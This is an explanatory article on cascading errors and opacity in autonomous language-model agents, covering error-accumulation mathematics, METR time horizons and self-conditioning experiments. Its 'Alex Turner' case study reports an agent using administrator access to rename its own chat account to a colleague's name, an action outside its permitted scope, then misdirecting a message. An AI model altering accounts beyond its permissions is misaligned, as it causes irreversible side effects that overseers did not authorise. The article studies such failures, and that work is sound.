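# Cascading errors and opaque decisions in autonomous AI agents

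## Agents, autonomy and cascading errors

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write and run code, search the web, fill in forms and send messages. A cascading error is an error that causes further errors because later steps, or other agents, rely on it. An agent that misreads a file name at step 4 may edit the wrong file at step 9, test the wrong program at step 15 and report at step 20 that everything works. Each later step can be sensible given what came before it, so the original error is hard to find afterwards.

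Most of the vocabulary for studying such cascades comes from engineers of dependable computers, who have spent decades defining what it means for a system to go wrong. The cases come from researchers who study language-model agents.

### The agent loop

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and determines when it stops. The model only produces text. The harness gives it the instructions, the history so far and the latest result. The model returns text that names an action, and the harness executes the action and adds the outcome to the history. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

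One example is OpenHands, the open-source harness that Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) used for most of their tests of office work in *TheAgentCompany*. It gives the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser. After a browser action, the model typically receives a snapshot of the page and a text outline of its elements. If both omit something, the model cannot take it into account.

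One round of reasoning, action and observed result is a *step*. A *run* is the whole sequence of steps from the start of the task to its end; papers often call it a trajectory. Wang and colleagues write a run as

*x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ

where *x* is the state of the agent and its surroundings, *a* an action, *o* the observed result, and *t* the number of actions in the run. The state is what makes cascades possible, because it carries over. It includes the text in the model's context, any notes that the harness stores in a separate memory, and the files and accounts that the agent has already altered. A context holds a limited amount of text, so harnesses for long runs often summarise or drop older material, and a summary can change the standing of a fact. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified".

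Step counts from different papers are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues count calls to the model, while others count tool calls, log events, tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) or hours. A run can also be longer than its task requires. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A failed run may therefore be long because it was already failing, so a correlation between length and failure is weak evidence of which came first.

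### Three measures of autonomy

Most definitions of autonomy start from the absence of human involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, follows the OECD in describing autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission before every action. They name their five levels after the user's role in each: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

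A single scale of this kind is convenient for certificates and policies, but too coarse for analysing cascading errors, because at least three quantities can vary independently.

In one sense, an agent's autonomy is the number of steps it takes between human checks, so an agent with low autonomy pauses often for approval. At the fourth of five levels in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), people handle exceptions but do not oversee individual steps. The more steps an agent takes unchecked, the more work it can build on a mistake before a person has a chance to see it.

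*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats permission to change outside systems as its own axis, which it calls agency, and adds that access to information limits an agent as much as its range of actions does. A coding agent may work for hours on a sealed test machine without being able to change anything outside it. An assistant that can move money but must ask before each transfer has less autonomy but more agency. This permission determines whether an error can have effects outside the run, such as a payment or a deleted record, that restarting the agent will not undo.

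**Number of agents acting on one another's output** A manager agent can divide a literature search among ten others, none of which may alter anything outside the system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts delegation to subordinates at the top of its scale, one level above independent execution, but plenty of systems would not fit that order. The number of handoffs grows with the number of agents, and at each one the receiving agent may get a claim without the evidence behind it.

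### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that everyday speech treats as the same. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. That wording is deliberate, because an observer can often see an error or a failure in a log, but identifying the fault takes a judgement about causes, and two careful people may disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore speak of a *candidate* cause.

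Many errors never become failures. A wrong value may be in a part of the state that no later operation uses, it may be overwritten before it is used, or a spare component may compensate for it. An error that is present but undetected is *latent*. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a chain in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, and the error propagates until it causes a failure. In the chain's last link, the failure of one component is a fault for the next component that depends on it, which is the classical form of a cascade.

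An agent's memory can contain false information that passes a conventional integrity check, a problem that older systems had to a much smaller degree. The check confirms only that nothing has altered an item since it was saved, but whether the item is correct depends on what it means and where it came from. For example, the entry "The client approved the budget" would pass even if the client had not approved it.

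An error cascades when a later step goes wrong because it used a wrong state left by an earlier step, and would probably have gone right with the correct state. Several mistakes in one run are not enough, since a long run offers many chances for unrelated errors. Wang and colleagues distinguish *contamination*, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong state, from *cascade*, in which one error influences several later events. The broad sense of cascading error covers both.

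In work on agents, "silent failure" is a natural name for a failed run whose last step shows no sign that anything went wrong. But Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase for a system that stops delivering any service at all. They call a failure without a warning an *unsignaled* failure.

Faults can also arise when the conditions around an unchanged model change. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those it now operates in, for instance when a supplier redesigns a web form or a database starts to record prices in another currency.

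### Two kinds of opacity

People call agents opaque for two reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

A language model is opaque because it produces each piece of text by arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers, and those numbers have no labels to show an engineer why the model took one action rather than another. Many models write out their *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought, before they act, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists review by people or software among the uses of this text. But the model produces this text by the same kind of computation, so it takes experiments to find out whether the text gives the real reasons for an action.

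The record of an agent's actions would remain opaque even if the model were perfectly transparent. The log of a long run may be too long for anyone to read carefully. Some test runs exceed 20 million tokens, and Wang and colleagues excluded logs of more than 200,000 characters from their own reading because, they reasoned, neither people nor models read logs that long in one pass. Logs also list events in order but usually do not show which source a claim came from or which earlier result an action relied on. Wang and colleagues call the accumulated lack of such links *observability debt*. Better record-keeping can reduce this debt, but it would not make the model's internal computation easier to understand.

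### The "Alex Turner" run

One published run illustrates most of these concepts. It comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark in which Xu and colleagues simulate a small software firm with a code repository, file store, project tracker and chat service. A second language model plays the agent's colleagues. Wang and colleagues later described the run step by step from the released log.

An agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login to the company chat. It opened the page for managing user accounts with its second browser action. Seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the staff directory now listed two people of that name. It then guessed addresses for the repository and the company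 wiki and tried two web searches, all without success. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". After that, it answered every prompt from the harness to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner, which it did 81 times. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing copied and no server running.

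Wang and colleagues place the fault at the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. The task failed because it required a copied repository and a running server, and there was neither. Two errors lie between that decision and the failure. One is in the chat service, where an account carries a false name. The other is in the agent's context, which from the message onwards records as fact that Alex Turner has received the question. The agent reuses this second error, and every waiting turn follows from it. Waiting for a while would have been reasonable if Turner had received the question.

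It is less certain whether the renaming caused the misdirected message. The log shows the order of the two events but doesn't prove that one led to the other. The real Alex Turner (a simulated person) was still in the directory, and a message to him might well have rescued the task despite the false name. The renaming is therefore the *first mistake*, the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence then available, but there is a good case that the message was the *decisive error*, the one that in hindsight determined the outcome. The word "adjudged" in the 2004 definition allows for this sort of dispute.

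The screen showed evidence of the error twice, first in the directory listing, which included the duplicate name, and then in the conversation header, which showed Mike Chen's name. The agent acted on neither. The harness did not compare the name in the greeting with the recipient's name, nor did it stop the run after a set number of identical replies.

Only two of the run's actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent, and nobody reversed either. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would not have helped, since the account belongs to the chat service. Wang and colleagues describe a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and the budget. The run would have been faulty even if it had succeeded, because the permitted actions did not include editing the user directory. An agent that reported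 it could not reach Alex Turner and stopped would have failed safely.

This case also shows both kinds of opacity. The log is short enough to read in full, but readers still can't tell from it why the model treated renaming an account as a way to find a person. The record has also caused confusion. Xu and colleagues write that the agent renamed "another user", whereas Wang and colleagues report from the log that it renamed itself. The later account is much more detailed and probably right.

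### What different kinds of evidence can answer

A single run like this one shows that such a chain of errors can happen and lets readers examine each step, but it doesn't show how often such chains occur. Nova Pro completed fewer than 2% of the benchmark's tasks, and newer models may fail less often or in other ways.

Mathematical models can show how an agent's chance of success changes as a run grows longer, given assumed probabilities that each step goes wrong and that the agent notices and repairs its errors. They cannot show whether real agents match those assumptions. Controlled experiments can test part of this. Planting an error in an otherwise sound run and comparing it with the same run left alone shows whether the error *causes* later ones, at least for the tasks and AI models tested.

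Step-by-step studies of failed runs show where mistakes entered under natural conditions, how far they travelled and what evidence went unused. The runs were chosen because they failed, so these studies provide little information about how common failure is, or how often a similar mistake did no harm. Reports from deployed systems, including accidents, show which permissions and side effects matter outside a laboratory, but they seldom include a count of the runs that went well. Tests of monitors measure how many real failures a monitor flags and how many sound runs it flags by mistake. The results hold for the failures in the test set, and a monitor that reads only the agent's final report would have difficulty catching an error like the message to Mike Chen, which that report described as a question to Alex Turner.

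## Mathematical models of error accumulation

The simplest model of error accumulation assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps in 37% of runs and 500 steps in fewer than 1%.

None of the model's assumptions holds exactly for real agents. It is still a good starting point, because more realistic models change these assumptions one at a time, which makes it possible to see which ones matter.

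### Constant accuracy and no correction

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task *H* that an agent completes with a chosen probability *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete a 693-step task equally often, because for accuracies close to 1 the task length at a given success rate is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate. But if the agent has to finish 99% of the time, 99.9% accuracy is enough for only about 10 steps.

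Researchers have drawn both pessimistic and optimistic conclusions from the formula. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the pessimistic argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He argued that if each token has a fixed chance of being wrong, the chance that a text is entirely right falls exponentially towards zero as it gets longer, so models that write one token after another will never be reliable on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra to argue for rapid progress. To have a 50% chance of completing 128 steps instead of 64, an agent has to raise its accuracy per step only from 98.92% to 99.46%, and doubling again to 256 steps takes just another 0.27 of a percentage point. Tests of single steps would therefore show smaller and smaller gains even while the length of task an agent could complete kept doubling.

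The arithmetic in both arguments is correct. They differ on whether accuracy per step will keep improving, which the formula cannot determine. Sinha and colleagues adopt its assumptions only for illustration, but in their own experiments the error rate rises during a run.

### Autonomy as the interval between checks

The formula *p*ⁿ has no term for autonomy. One way to add it is to let the agent work for *k* steps between checks, and to assume that each check finds and repairs every error. If the error rate per step is *e* = 1 − *p*, the chance of at least one error before a check is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ.

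That is the chance that something goes wrong, but for cascades it matters more how much work comes to rest on the error. Step number *j* after a check is sound only if all *j* steps so far were right, which has probability *p*ʲ. It is therefore at or after an unrepaired error with probability 1 − *p*ʲ. Adding this up over the whole interval gives the expected number of affected steps:

*A* = *k* − *p*(1 − *p*ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)

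Dividing by *k* gives the affected share. The results below use an error rate of 1% per step. The last column no longer assumes that checks are perfect. Instead, each check has a 50% chance of finding an existing error, and a missed error carries over into the next interval.

| Steps between checks | Chance of an error before the check | Share of steps affected, perfect checks | Share of steps affected, checks that work half the time |
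|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3% | 7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 57% | 77% |

Mediocre checks every 5 steps leave less work affected by errors than perfect checks every 50 steps. This holds only where a check can undo the damage, so the model does not cover payments or sent messages.

For small error rates, the expected number of affected steps per interval grows roughly with the square of *k*. When *ek* is well below 1, the probability 1 − *p*ʲ is close to *ej*, and the sum over the interval is *e*(1 + 2 + … + *k*) = *ek*(*k* + 1)/2. Lengthening the interval from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the expected number of affected steps by more than seventy, from 0.15 to 10.9. The approximation fails for long intervals. At *k* = 200 it gives 201 affected steps out of 200, while the exact figure is 114. A run of fixed length contains fewer intervals when each one is longer, so the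 total number of affected steps over the run grows in proportion to *k* rather than *k*².

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell found similar quadratic growth in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's decisions. Suppose the program departs from the expert with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and a bad step adds at most 1 to its loss. Over *T* steps, the program's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as ε*T*². The reason is much the same as above. One departure can take the program into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it may do badly at every remaining step, which is almost the whole run if the departure comes early.

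Ross and Bagnell's result is a worst-case upper bound, whereas the check model gives an average under fixed assumptions. They assume nothing about how the program behaves after it leaves the expert's path. If it usually returned to the path within a few steps, the extra cost would grow only in proportion to *T*, because growth with *T*² depends on errors that persist.

### Errors that make the next error likelier

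An agent may get back on track without a check, or it may go wrong again because it went wrong before. A model with two states allows for both. Let *a* be the probability of an error after a correct step and *c* the probability of an error after a wrong one. If in the long run a share *w* of steps is wrong, then

*w* = *a*(1 − *w*) + *cw*, which gives *w* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *c*)

Suppose the chance of an error is 1% after a correct step (*a*) and *c* after a wrong one. The long-run share of wrong steps is then 1% if errors have no influence on one another (*c* = 1%), 2% if *c* is 50%, 9% if *c* is 90%, and 50% if *c* is 99%. The share rises sharply only when *c* is close to 100% because a streak of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − *c*) steps on average, which is 2 steps when *c* is 50% and 100 steps when it is 99%. Estimating *a* and *c* for real agents requires step-by-step studies of their runs.

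This model also produces a rising error rate without any change in the agent. If the agent starts from a correct state, its error rate at step *t* is *w*[1 − (*c* − *a*)ᵗ]. For *a* = 1% and *c* = 90%, the rate is 1% at the first step and 6% at the tenth, and it levels off at about 9%. Accuracy plotted against step number would therefore decline and then level off, only because each error makes another more likely. The plot alone cannot distinguish this cause from fatigue or a crowded context.

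How much *c* matters depends on what counts as success. If one wrong step is fatal, *c* is irrelevant, and the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, which is the original formula. If success depends only on being in a correct state at the end, the chance levels off at 1 − *w*. For a run of 200 steps with *a* = 1% and *c* = 90%, the chance of success is 13% under the fatal-error rule and 91% under the final-state rule. The difference comes entirely from the 10% chance, at each step after an error, of returning to a correct state. Of the assumptions behind *p*ⁿ, "no correction" probably affects the result most.

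The 81 consecutive waiting turns in the "Alex Turner" run illustrate a *c* close to 1. A weakness of the model is that each step's outcome depends only on the previous step. A wrong entry in an agent's notes can go unused for forty correct steps and then cause an error, and a correct step does not necessarily fix an earlier error.

### Parallel agents and a hub

Agents working in parallel can also accumulate errors. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job, each goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and one wrong part spoils the result. The job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is the check-interval formula with agents in place of steps. With ten agents and a 5% error rate, the job fails about 40% of the time.

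Now route all the work through a hub, an agent that inspects each part and has errors put right before it combines them. If the hub catches a share *d* of errors, a part is wrong in the end only when its agent errs and the hub misses it, which has probability *e*(1 − *d*). The job then fails with probability

1 − [1 − *e*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ

If the hub catches 75% of errors (*d* = 75%), the failure rate falls from 40% to 12%. The hub would have to catch about 90% of errors to match a single agent's 5% failure rate. Hubs also make mistakes. If the hub caught 75% of errors but spoiled the combined result 5% of the time, the failure rate would be 16%.

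The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all run on the same model. If all ten always erred together, the job without a hub would fail only 5% of the time, but a hub running on that model might well accept the same false claim. A realistic *d* therefore has to be measured on errors that these agents actually make, because a hub may catch artificial errors far more easily. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a preprint on the wiring of agent systems, allows for correlated errors in its bounds on how much redundant checking can reduce errors.

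Voting depends even more on independence. If nine agents answered one question independently, each with a 5% error rate, a majority would be wrong about three times in 100,000. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that voting helps when a model's errors differ between attempts, as they tend to in reasoning. When the model lacks a fact, every attempt fails in the same way, so voting doesn't help.

### Whether every token counts

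Arbuzov and colleagues aim mainly at another assumption of *p*ⁿ, that every unit of output carries the same risk. They argue that a small minority of "key" tokens hold a text together: factual claims, logical connectives, references back to earlier material. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, so their error rate is tiny and shrinks as context builds up. With *m* key tokens among *n*, the chance of a correct text becomes roughly

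(1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵐ × (1 − *e*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

The estimate of how many tokens are key comes from earlier work in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of a fatal error, the text would be right about once in 23,000 attempts, but if only 90 of them (9%) carried that risk, it would be right 40% of the time.

But if key tokens remain a fixed 9% of the text, reliability still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly, and at 10,000 tokens the chance is back to roughly one in 8,000. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens, *m*, grows more slowly than the length of the text, *n*. If *m* grows with the logarithm of *n*, reliability falls as a power of length, and if it grows with the square root, reliability falls as a "stretched" exponential. If *m* stops growing altogether, length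 no longer matters once the agent has made the key decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that *m* grows slowly. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

The paper's challenge to the assumption of equal risk is convincing. It is much less clear that the number of critical decisions levels off during an agent's run, because the agent keeps receiving new results and must decide how to respond to each. A book-length argument may rest on a limited number of commitments, as the paper suggests, but debugging a large program may not. The paper's account of what happens after a key mistake is also less reassuring than its formula, because the text that follows stays consistent with the wrong commitment, making the result fluent but wrong.

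### METR's time horizons

Measurements of how success falls with task length come mainly from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

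*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a model's ability precisely only if the model fails a good number of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks.

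In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The figure is second-hand and best treated as approximate.

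The update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

METR's original measurements have two limits that matter for error accumulation. First, METR publishes no 99% horizon, although long unattended work requires reliability of about that level. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Second, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. A horizon therefore reflects the errors left after an agent has corrected what it could, on tasks where correction was usually possible. It provides little information about work in which a single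 wrong action cannot be undone.

Results on everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those needing four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far short of a week. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats such data as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. But different tasks and standards of success could account for much of the gap, so it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

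### The half-life debate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the decline in METR's data reflects a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent runs the same risk of failing for every minute that a task would take a person. This is the *p*ⁿ model with human minutes in place of steps. Under this model, the agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life.

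In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought that if the pattern is real, it suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

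Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then predict 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the graph pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same shape.

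Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model for agents in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing new fits of the Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, here κ, that sets whether the hazard falls over time (κ below 1), stays constant (κ equal to 1) or rises (κ above 1). Every model had a κ below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had a κ of about 0.37. With κ at 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of some length succeeds 35% of the time on tasks twice as long, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. The revision also lowers predicted success on very short tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about half a minute under this Weibull curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times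 longer, so Ord concluded that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling hazard is not evidence that an agent becomes safer once it has survived the early steps, because the curves compare different tasks, which vary in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half one of 10 minutes, with a constant hazard in each, average success is 47% at one hour and 44% at two. A single constant hazard across all tasks would give 22% at two hours, the square of 47%. The hazard therefore appears to fall steeply although it never changes within any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

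METR's data look much like that. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's figures are ambiguous in the same way. Success fell from 46% to 35%, much less than the fall to 21% that squaring the first rate would give, but it also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain infrastructure code. Both sets of results challenge the assumption of equal difficulty, but neither is evidence that agents become more reliable as they go along.

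Zhao proves that a Weibull curve fitted across tasks sets only a lower limit on κ within a task. If the fitted value is 0.6, the true value could be 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard within a task could fall, stay constant or rise.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance that the two-hour run succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first. The single task that is as likely to succeed as both one-hour runs together is then shorter than two hours, whereas it is longer if the hazard falls.

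Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard, as compounding errors would produce. The newer data are less clear. Among the models for which Zhao could compare runs launched at different times, three of five showed the same pattern, but none of ten did when he kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao credits AI assistants with much of the preprint's mathematics, though the central identity can be checked in one line.

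The test assumes that runs of a task are independent given its difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty does not change with task length. Interpreting the result as something that happens during a run also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm this, because no task in them appears at two lengths. An apparently rising hazard could instead mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To address this, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, and planting errors along the way.

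## Controlled experiments on long tasks and groups of agents

Before Zhao suggested planting errors during a run, Sinha and colleagues had done something similar with a much simpler task they designed. They chose how many of a model's earlier answers were wrong and measured the effect on its next answer. Researchers can apply the same method to groups of agents by planting a false claim with one agent and counting how many others come to rely on it.

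### The running-sum task

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. In the running-sum task, only the third kind of failure is possible. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn (one message to the model and one reply), it received a word, looked up the number, added it to the total and replied with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task requires, and the sequence of words is the plan.

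Sinha and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. *Task accuracy* at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If a model makes its first mistake at turn 5 and adds correctly from then on, the run counts against task accuracy from turn 5 onward, but against turn accuracy only at turn 5. Carrying over a wrong total does not by itself lower turn accuracy, so a fall means the model is making new mistakes more often.

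In the basic test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Under the formula *p*ⁿ, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped noticeably soon after the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones from the same family, although most did about equally well on the first turn.

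In further tests, the models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. When they were given each number and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly over the run. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The hard part seems to be keeping track of a changing state while doing something else, as an agent does when it edits files or works through a list of customers.

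Sinha and colleagues also counted more trivial failures as errors. In roughly a tenth of cases, a model broke the required format, for instance by writing out a whole sum where only the total was allowed.

### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The longer context could have caused this, or earlier errors could have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. Any further loss when some replies are wrong must come from the errors, because the length is the same.

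Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of the errors *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training, in which language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, because a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. The same tendency is useful when the context contains good examples to imitate.

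A larger model helps with long contexts but not with self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the planted errors increased. In the two-state model of error accumulation, this would mean that scale reduces *a*, the chance of an error after a correct step, much more than it reduces *c*, the chance of an error after a wrong one. The two-state model fits the experiment only loosely, because the experiment varies the errors in the whole history and *c* depends only on the previous step.

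Sinha and colleagues also tested remedies. When told to recheck their total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their contexts sooner and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better. The model could do without the earlier turns because the latest total contains everything it needs from them. This is rarely true of an agent's work; an agent repairing a program, for example, has to remember which fixes it has already tried.

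The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier answers. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but that test is harder to interpret because planting a wrong answer beneath correct reasoning makes the history contradict itself.

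It is too early to conclude that reasoning protects agents from their own errors. The running-sum task leaves all the original words in view, so a model can ignore a wrong total and recalculate it from the beginning. The agent in the "Alex Turner" run could not undo its mistakes by reasoning again, because it had already renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words in a single message, with no earlier turns, and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get beyond six. The results show how much reasoning extends what a model can do in a single turn, but not whether GPT-5 would stay accurate after a history full of its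 own mistakes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### The size of cascades

Self-conditioning explains why errors might cluster, but a test at turn 100 doesn't show how long a cluster lasts. In *World Model Science*, which appeared in September 2026 ahead of a conference the following year, Song and Cai (2027) measure how long clusters last in several environments, including a logic puzzle, simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and a text-based household in which an agent finds and moves objects. They use the log of each run to reconstruct the state of the world that the agent's behaviour implies, then compare it with the true state. The difference gives an error score for each step. They define a cascade as an unbroken stretch of steps with scores above a fixed threshold, and its size as the sum of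 those scores.

The method comes from physics. When sand falls grain by grain onto a pile, most slides are small and a few are enormous. Their sizes follow a *power law*, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. If the power is 2, slides ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. By contrast, the chance of an unbroken series of independent errors shrinks exponentially with its length.

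In the shop task, errors clustered more than independent errors with the same average rate would. A two-state model reproduced more of this clustering than a model with independent errors. A power law with an upper cut-off and a lognormal curve, which also has a long tail, both fitted the cascade sizes better than a pure power law. Large cascades were therefore more common than independence would predict, but their size was limited. In the puzzle, the largest cascade grew from 7 to 490 as Song and Cai lengthened the runs. Part of that growth was inevitable because a short run cannot contain a long cascade.

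Clustered errors are weaker evidence of causation than a planted error. If the middle of a customer's request is unusually complicated, several errors may occur there without one causing another. Song and Cai could test causation more directly in the puzzle by varying how deeply its steps depended on earlier results. At a dependency depth of one, paired runs drifted apart by an average of only 0.12 on their measure. At depths from two to eight, the average was about 1.9, and the drift levelled off after roughly 7 to 12 steps. Increasing the depth beyond two therefore added little drift in this puzzle.

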